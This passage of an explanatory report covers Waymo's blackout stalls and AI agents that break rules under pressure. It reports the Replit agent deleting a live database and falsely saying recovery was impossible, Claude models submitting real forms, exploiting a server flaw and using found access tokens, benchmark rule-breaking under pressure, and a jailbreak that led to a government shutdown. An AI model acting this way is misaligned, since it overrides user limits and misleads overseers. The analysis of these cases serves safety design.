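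In a fuller account to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests to remote staff rose well above normal and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

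Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. They mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. The number also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

The stops still did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and came upon a disabled Waymo. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The city could hardly spare dispatchers for these calls,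 because its 911 line was receiving about 40% more calls than usual that day.

The city acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without an effective response. Despite this warning, Waymo called the outage a novel challenge.

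Waymo at first would not tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. It released the number of stops three weeks later. It apologised at a city hearing in March but, according to SFCTA, declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

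Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic lights. A sudden rise in such requests now sets off an internal alert. The company also says it has improved staffing for major incidents and given hotline staff more training.

Marking the blackout shortens the queue by letting cars cross more junctions without a human check. That is reasonable if they cross safely alone. Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without incident, but 7,000 crossings without a crash only rule out, with 95% confidence, a crash rate above about 1 in 2,300. At that rate, a similar outage would cause about three crashes. Remote staff had also approved some of the crossings, so the total is weaker evidence that cars cross safely alone.

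### When staff can no longer keep up

The number of staff needed to answer every request is

*N* = *R* × *m* / 60

where *R* is the number of requests per hour and *m* is the number of minutes each check takes. If *N* is greater than the number of staff available, a queue forms and keeps growing until requests fall or more staff arrive.

Waymo has not published either figure for the power cut, so this example assumes that 800 cars are in the blackout and each check takes 2 minutes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars. If 70 staff did nothing but these checks, they could complete 2,100 an hour.

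| Requests per car per hour | Total requests per hour | Staff needed | Queue after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 27 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 2 | 1,600 | 54 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 3 | 2,400 | 80 | 150 cars | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 3,200 | 107 | 550 cars | 16 minutes |

Staff can confirm every crossing only if each car sends no more than about 2.6 requests an hour, or one every 23 minutes. If a car reached a traffic light that had lost power every two minutes, staff could confirm only about one in eleven of its crossings. Seventy people can normally serve thousands of cars because the cars need help at different times, but in a power cut hundreds need it at once.

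A real queue would grow more slowly than the table shows, because a car already waiting sends no new requests. But gridlock makes a junction harder to judge, and if each check took 3 minutes instead of 2, the staff could complete only 1,400 an hour. Even two requests per car would then be too many.

Hiring enough people for the worst evening of the year would be expensive, since most of them would usually have nothing to do. Shortening each check to 15 seconds would let 70 staff answer 16,800 requests an hour, but they would have little more chance to question what they saw than a Patriot crew with a missile warning on its screen.

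A safer system would also specify what the car does if no operator answers. After 30 seconds, for example, it could turn away from the junction or park at the kerb. Unlike the Cruise car, it would not have just hit anything, so moving would be much less risky. The company should also stop sending cars into an area before waits grow too long. In the example, with each car making three requests an hour, it would take only 14 minutes for waits to exceed two minutes. On the night of the power cut, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged.

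### Rules for remote staff and stalled cars

The senator's office found in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance. Each company decided how much delay to accept and whether staff needed a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad, where the company requires only a local licence.

A 2024 California law required driverless car companies to staff, by 1 July 2026, a telephone line on which emergency services can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The law also covers electronic boundaries that keep the cars away from emergency scenes. A company could answer every call promptly and still leave hundreds of cars waiting at junctions. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new Texas rules that require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan.

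San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. The city's argument is stronger because a larger fleet can block more streets at once, and the city cannot plan for that without knowing where cars tend to stall. After another traffic breakdown on 4 July, the mayor wrote to the state asking for tighter rules, KQED reports. In August the CPUC still let Waymo expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and start service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

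*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Several had driven into a closed construction area, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, after which Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

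The ban covers only freeways and lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Waymo says its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That is a strong record, but it is an average over all kinds of driving, so it does not establish that the cars now recognise a closed lane.

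## AI agents: experiments and incidents under pressure

An *AI agent* is a language model that can act as well as write. Software gives the model a goal and a set of *tools*, such as commands that search a database or submit a form. The model chooses a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again, often for dozens of steps without human involvement.

An AI agent under time pressure has usually received a message that a deadline is near, and the message can change what the agent does even if it has ample time to check. The agent seldom has only seconds to decide, as Patriot crews and airline pilots sometimes do. In one experiment, the most urgent messages set a deadline less than an hour away. The agent could take at most 156 turns, which would take 26 minutes at 10 seconds a turn.

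A deadline stated in a message may be false. Criminals send technology companies false emergency requests because urgency discourages checking, and an agent that skips checks whenever a message sounds urgent can be fooled in the same way. Some time pressure is real, such as when an agent has a limited number of steps or a cyberattack is still spreading. But an agent can often ask someone before it acts, and waiting for the answer may do little harm.

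### A forbidden tool that works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether pressure makes agents break an explicit rule. Its 979 scenarios are in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which covers agents copying themselves or evading oversight. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause real harm.

In each scenario, the agent had a task and two tools for completing it. One tool was safe. The instructions forbade the other and described the harm it would cause. The researchers made the safe tool return an error every time and told the agent that the fault was in the system behind it. The agent could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

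Each run began without pressure. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages and had up to 12 turns after each. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses and threats to replace the agent. In the deadline runs, the time left fell from more than six months to less than an hour. The messages also came from increasingly senior sources, from automated systems to executives and board members.

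The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool at any point. Across 12 models, the average score rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% by the end of the full sequence. All six kinds of pressure raised it.

The full sequence also gave agents many more chances to break the rule. Suppose an agent uses the forbidden tool in a fraction *b* of scenarios at the first level, and pressure has no effect. If it had the same independent chance at each of the 13 levels, the fraction that ended in a violation would be

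1 − (1 − *b*)¹³

This is the most that repetition alone could produce if the average rate stayed constant. Real scenarios differ, and an agent that obeys the rule once in a given scenario may well obey it every time.

| Model | No pressure | Full sequence | Ceiling from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
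| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | Almost 100% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored above its ceiling. Pressure probably affected other models too, but these totals can't show how much. Measuring that would have required a comparison group that received 12 neutral reminders.

More than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the pressure contributed to them. However, GPT-4o also gave up at about half of the levels, and each new message got it working again, so a neutral reminder might have had some of the same effect.

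The experiment's results on tool names are more convincing, because both versions used the same sequence of messages. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 12.2% to 47.1%. Both models seem to have relied heavily on the name, even though the instructions spelled out the consequences.

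When asked directly, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that the forbidden tool was not allowed. A company therefore learns little about how an agent will behave by asking it about the rules.

The rates do not predict how often agents break rules in ordinary work, where a safe tool rarely fails every time. The agents may also have behaved differently because the setting was simulated, and the messages did not adapt to their replies.

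### When obeying the rule means failing the task

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) combined urgency with tasks that the rules made difficult or impossible. They adapted 1,000 tasks from travel planning, web browsing, general tool use and medical advice, and ran them at low and high pressure.

In one task, an agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight. It searched the railway timetables and found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request stressed urgency, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". In the version without urgency, it found the same delay and told the user that no permitted route would get them there in time.

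The table gives the average share of rules the agents followed and the share of tasks they completed. A task counted as complete even if the agent broke a rule to finish it. If the task was impossible within the rules, a well-explained refusal also counted.

| Model | Rules followed, low to high pressure | Tasks completed, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% to 32% | 13% to 9% |
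| Qwen3-32B | 46% to 33% | 12% to 12% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% to 40% | 48% to 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% to 47% | 66% to 59% |
| GPT-4o | 71% to 55% | 61% to 69% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit that argument, but Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and also completed fewer tasks. Even at low pressure, no model followed more than 71% of the rules, so removing urgency would solve only part of the problem.

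GPT-4o also rated how far each agent argued its way around a rule, on a scale from 0 to 5. Qwen3-8B scored 1.6 and GPT-4o itself scored 4.6. Human raters agreed with the automated ratings in 92.3% of a sample of 300, so the ratings probably describe accurately what the agents wrote. But an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its choice.

Stating the rules more prominently helped Qwen3-32B under pressure but made GPT-4o slightly worse. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan for violations, another easy and obvious remedy, did not help either.

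The researchers had more success with "pressure isolation", in which one call to the model condenses the messages and errors into a neutral summary and a second call, given only the summary, makes the plan. This raised the share of rules Gemini 2.5 Pro followed under high pressure from 47% to 56%. GPT-4o gained less than 2 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between low and high pressure shrank from 13 points to about 5, but mostly because the model did worse at low pressure.

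Isolation could also hide a real emergency. If a patient is deteriorating, the planner needs to know how fast. The summary should keep facts such as the patient's blood pressure and when it was measured, and leave out pleading and threats.

The stakes in this experiment were hypothetical, and the design does not cleanly separate the effect of urgent wording from that of blocked options. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released several generations of agents. The rates may be quite different for current models, though the incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026 show newer models still working around obstacles.

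### Replit: a freeze the agent could ignore

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it.

Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

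Nobody had authorised the deletion. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, because the model produces it afterwards, when asked. If the queries did come back empty, the agent should have found out why. A faulty query can return nothing from a full database, and deleting data would not fix the query.

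The agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, but he recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. A false report like the agent's can do more damage than the original mistake, since a user who believes it may stop trying to recover the data.

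Lemkin noticed the loss himself. He also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data, which would make damage harder to spot. The published accounts do not establish how long the database had been missing.

The agent faced no deadline or emergency, so it had no reason to depart from normal procedure. The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable change, because it works even when the agent ignores instructions.

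### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says some of the sites belonged to US government agencies and calls the real-world impact minimal.

In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted a tip saying the sender recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

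Anthropic had authorised the test but had not clearly stated its limits. The instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but they did not mention submitting forms. According to the company, the transcript suggests that Claude was producing example content and did not intend to deceive anyone. Police could still have wasted hours on the tip. The people who designed the test should have foreseen that a form on a live website might reach someone.

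In other cases, models broke clearer limits. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an unreleased model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times in the same evaluation, the copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, and the model then went to the real site and submitted the real form. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form because it expected one more confirmation page.

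Models also got around technical obstacles. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in a local government website's settings and used them to reach data that normally required a fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given.

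None of these accounts mentions a deadline. As in both experiments, the agent could not complete the task in the permitted way, but another way was available. In most cases it could have reported the problem and stopped, and the only consequence would have been an unfinished test.

A sender cannot recall a submitted form, though the recipient can discard it. The police website marked the Philadelphia tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic could not have counted on that safeguard, which the police controlled.

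Claude submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The criticism is fair, because a company that lets agents use live websites can record every form they submit and have someone review them the same day.

Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models. The cut-off is crude but sensible, because no one has to decide in advance which of millions of websites are safe for testing.

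### Searching millions of records afterwards

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

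Here the agents' authority to act depended on something false that the testers had told them. An agent can sometimes detect such an error. Mint reports that in one incident an unreleased model stopped its attack when it identified the target as a real organisation. That was the right decision, but a test should not depend on the agent making it. Before starting, the testers could have checked whether the test system could reach an outside website.

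The company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its agents had done. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts included a record of the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but went unnoticed until August.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. At one minute each, people would have needed about 153,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts, so some automation was unavoidable.

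A Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots, so people should read a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. If they read 3,000 and found no serious incident, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cleared transcripts contained one. Among 9.2 million transcripts, that could still mean thousands of incidents. Sampling can therefore reveal a reviewer that often misses incidents but not one that misses a few rare ones, and preventing an action is far more reliable than searching for it later.

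### How much an approval is worth

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

Users who approve 93% of requests may still be checking each one, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. These users would refuse 70 of the 1,000, which could include all 10 dangerous requests or none of them. If they refused at random, they would stop fewer than one of the 10 on average.

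A company could test how carefully users review requests by inserting harmless ones that look dangerous and counting how many users refuse them. It could also record how long users spend on each request and whether they open the proposed change. An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the approver examined, as with the analysts who approved air strikes in about 20 seconds.

Frequent requests for approval also encourage people to stop reading them. Another Anthropic study in early 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That is reasonable for edits they can undo, but a poor way to supervise a deletion, which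 can finish in a second, before they have time to step in.

The Norwegian hospital whose staff routinely overrode record permissions had a similar problem. The remedy is also similar, which is to let the agent do routine, reversible work without asking, so that people have time to review the remaining requests carefully. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 100 minutes. With five requests, the same person could spend 20 minutes on each in the same total time.

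### An emergency bypass for coding agents

If a faulty update is exposing customers' data at 3 a.m., waiting for two reviewers and a full set of tests could do more harm than a quick repair. A team can prepare for such emergencies with a bypass that requires a named owner, a reason, a scope and a follow-up.

In this example, the engineer on call would be responsible for the bypass and record the data leak as the reason. The bypass might cover only one service and allow the engineer to restore its previous version but not to touch the database. The next day, another engineer would check whether the emergency was real and whether the repair had stayed within those limits.

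These four elements cover most of an emergency decision route. The owner has predefined authority, and the recorded reason lets a reviewer check whether the trigger was met. The scope limits discretion, and the follow-up provides the review. The list omits what evidence the owner needs. At a minimum, the owner should take the few minutes needed to confirm that the leak exists and that the earlier version did not have it.

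An agent should be able to request the bypass but not open it. In both experiments, agents found reasons to treat a rule as optional, so an agent that could declare its own emergencies might do so whenever it got stuck on a task. The bypass should also expire automatically, perhaps after an hour, because a tired engineer may forget to close it.

The software has to enforce all this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, which stops it. Lemkin's freeze was advisory in this sense. A team can test a gate by rejecting a harmless action and then trying to carry it out.

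The system also has to check an agent's authority at the moment the agent makes a change. If a team reassigns a job from one agent to another, the first may never receive the message and may keep working as though it still had authority. Jarmak's solution is to number each period of ownership and have the protected system refuse any change that carries an old number. An emergency permission could expire in the same way, even if the agent didn't know it had expired.

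Backups need separate protection. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the agent could reach both the main data and the recovery data, and notes that a warning in the agent's instructions does not limit what it is able to do. If the agent's password does not allow it to delete the backup, a mistaken emergency repair is much less likely to become permanent.

Jarmak's recommendations on gates, ownership and backups draw on a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, and on benchmarks and cases from the author's own systems. The strength of the evidence varies by topic. Testing whether the bypass as a whole works would require comparing teams with and without it. The trial should measure how quickly teams repair real faults, how often they open the bypass without good reason and how many follow-ups they complete.

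### Every required condition must hold

A system can decide whether an agent may act by adding up points for and against. Lavi (2026) argues in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* that this is unsafe when some conditions are essential, because high scores on other conditions can make up for an essential one that is not met.

Suppose an agent tries to delete customer records that it has classified as duplicates. The system gives up to 0.4 points for the agent's confidence, 0.3 for compliance with written policy, 0.2 for urgency and 0.1 for authority, and it allows any action that scores at least 0.8. If the deletion gets full marks for the first three and none for authority, it scores 0.9 and the system allows it.

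Lavi proposes a rule that cannot make this trade. If *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the required conditions, each worth 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, the system allows action *a* only if

*C*₁(*a*) = *C*₂(*a*) = … = *C*ₙ(*a*) = 1

If any condition fails, the system postpones the action, passes it to a person or requests more information. The agent cannot delete the records without authority, however confident it is.

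Lavi constructs an action that lacks one condition but scores well on all the others, which proves that a points system is not equivalent to a rule requiring every condition. The proof is correct but does not establish much, because a points system that required full marks would also block every such action, and Lavi treats that system as the all-conditions rule in another form. The practical advice is still good, because a designer who adds up points may not notice that a high score for urgency can make up for a lack of authority.

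The harder problem is choosing the conditions, which Lavi leaves to each field. If the list includes "two reviewers have approved", the rule will block every emergency repair. A team therefore needs a separate, shorter list for emergencies. The bypass and the all-conditions rule could fit together like this:

| Condition | Ordinary change | Emergency bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Two reviewers approve | The named owner opens the bypass |
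| Evidence | All tests pass | The fault is confirmed and the repair passes a short test |
| Scope | The change matches what the reviewers saw | One service, for one hour |
| Recovery | A backup exists outside the agent's reach | The same |
| Later review | Routine monitoring | Another engineer checks the next day |

Every condition on the applicable list would still have to be met before acting, and the emergency list would leave out only the checks that take too long. Because the review happens later, it can't be a condition for acting, but the system could block another bypass until someone has completed the review.

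An agent should not report on whether its own conditions for acting are met. Replit's agent told its user that recovery was impossible when it was possible, and a rule that relied on such a report would be no safer than the agent. Separate software can check for a backup or an approval, but a person will need to judge some conditions, such as whether an action is proportionate.

Long checklists also block legitimate actions. If each of 10 checks wrongly fails 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, the system will stop about 18% of legitimate actions. That may be acceptable for deleting records but not for containing a cyberattack, so an emergency checklist should include only conditions that could change the decision.

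Lavi supports the rule with the formal argument and one hypothetical case, in which a platform is about to suspend a user's account on strong but incomplete evidence. The paper reports no experiment. A useful experiment would give the same agents a mix of harmful requests and real emergencies, then count the harmful actions the rule stopped and the urgent repairs it delayed.

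## Shutting down an AI model: the US order of June 2026 and the laws proposed since

A company can stop one AI agent by taking away its permissions, but a government that considers a whole model dangerous may want to stop everyone from using it. The US government first did this on 12 June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. No law set out when the government could shut down an AI model, so the department used its power over exports. Two members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed emergency powers designed for shutting down AI models.

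### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general use, so it offered Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations, to help them defend computer systems. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected.

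Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a *jailbreak*, a way past the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

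| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reaches Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
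| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, though both accounts could be true. A source at the company told Axios that Anthropic heard of a "national security threat" on the 1 p.m. call but got no details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

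According to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by Business Standard, Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans could in principle have kept access, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

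### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers American export controls. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement starts immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation normally needs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used such a letter, citing a regulation on military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China.

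iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick justified the order by warning of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence users would obtain the models. But he did not explain what they could do with the models, or why the order had to cover foreigners from friendly countries, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

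It is also doubtful that using an online model counts as exporting it. Sending someone the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a model, would probably count, but an ordinary user sends a question and receives an answer. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The bureau has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that people can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review calls this argument weak, because the rules also exempt some software that people could reverse engineer.

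Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face, since some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. He also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which they had not traditionally covered. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew it a week later.

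### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior officials called export controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. At least five other companies had contacted officials with concerns. According to Digital Today, the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings before the administration acted.

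Officials were also wary of who had access to Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

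The government's strongest argument is that the safeguards were protecting the public from a model its maker thought too dangerous to release without them. Nobody could rule out within a day that a jailbreak with minor results so far would later produce serious ones.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. It argued that if everyone had to withdraw models over such narrow flaws, nearly all new releases would stop.

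Anthropic later tested this claim more thoroughly. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight of the other models it tried could reproduce it, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained.

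On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the jailbreak. It ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the government had the same report and could have repeated the tests, and it has published nothing that contradicts them. Anthropic handled the dispute less well. It could have blocked the behaviour in Amazon's report, or paused Fable 5 for a few days while both sides ran tests, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said that would have prevented the order.

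According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, this report would change the assessment above. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

### The terms for switching the models back on

On 26 June, Lutnick made his first concession, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

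Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and the release of future models, and report malicious activity. DW reports that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

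Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring should detect someone who tries that often. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

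According to press accounts, officials in the talks wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no AI company can currently build them. The government settled for less, but for over two weeks Anthropic's customers could not know what would end the shutdown.

### The order and the five parts of an emergency route

The regulation contained a trigger, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the technology. But officials seem to have acted because of a flaw in the safeguards, and there was no rule for how serious such a flaw had to be. Lutnick's authority to send "is informed" letters was defined in advance, though it may not have covered using one to restrict an online service.

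There was no reduced standard of evidence either. In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The government may have had good evidence, but nobody had stated in advance what it needed to show, so neither Anthropic nor Congress could tell whether it was enough.

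The order had no end date and covered the whole world. A narrower one could have required Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 while the government tested the jailbreak. That would have frustrated some programmers but let everyone else keep using the model.

Nobody outside the executive branch had to review the decision. Members of Congress sent letters, which can embarrass a department but cannot undo an order. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem and what would lead him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In August, five senators asked the administration for public standards and an appeal process (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

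The order was therefore not an admissible fast decision, even if the danger was real. Whether it was a degraded one depends on what the law required. If Kessler is right, officials skipped no required check, and the fault lies in the route they used, which had no evidence standard, time limit or review. But the House members asked whether the export statute required interagency consultation and public notice first. If it did, officials dropped a required check without authority.

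The rule for skipping a blood test suggests that officials should have waited at least a day. They could have used the day to check whether other models produced the same results, and the answer could well have changed the decision. The risk of waiting was the extra harm that attackers could do with Fable 5 in that day, compared with the models that stayed online. Evidence of an attack in progress would have made that risk much greater, but officials have not published any.

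### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It is not yet law, and if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

The bill applies to companies that sell access to AI systems and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

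The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

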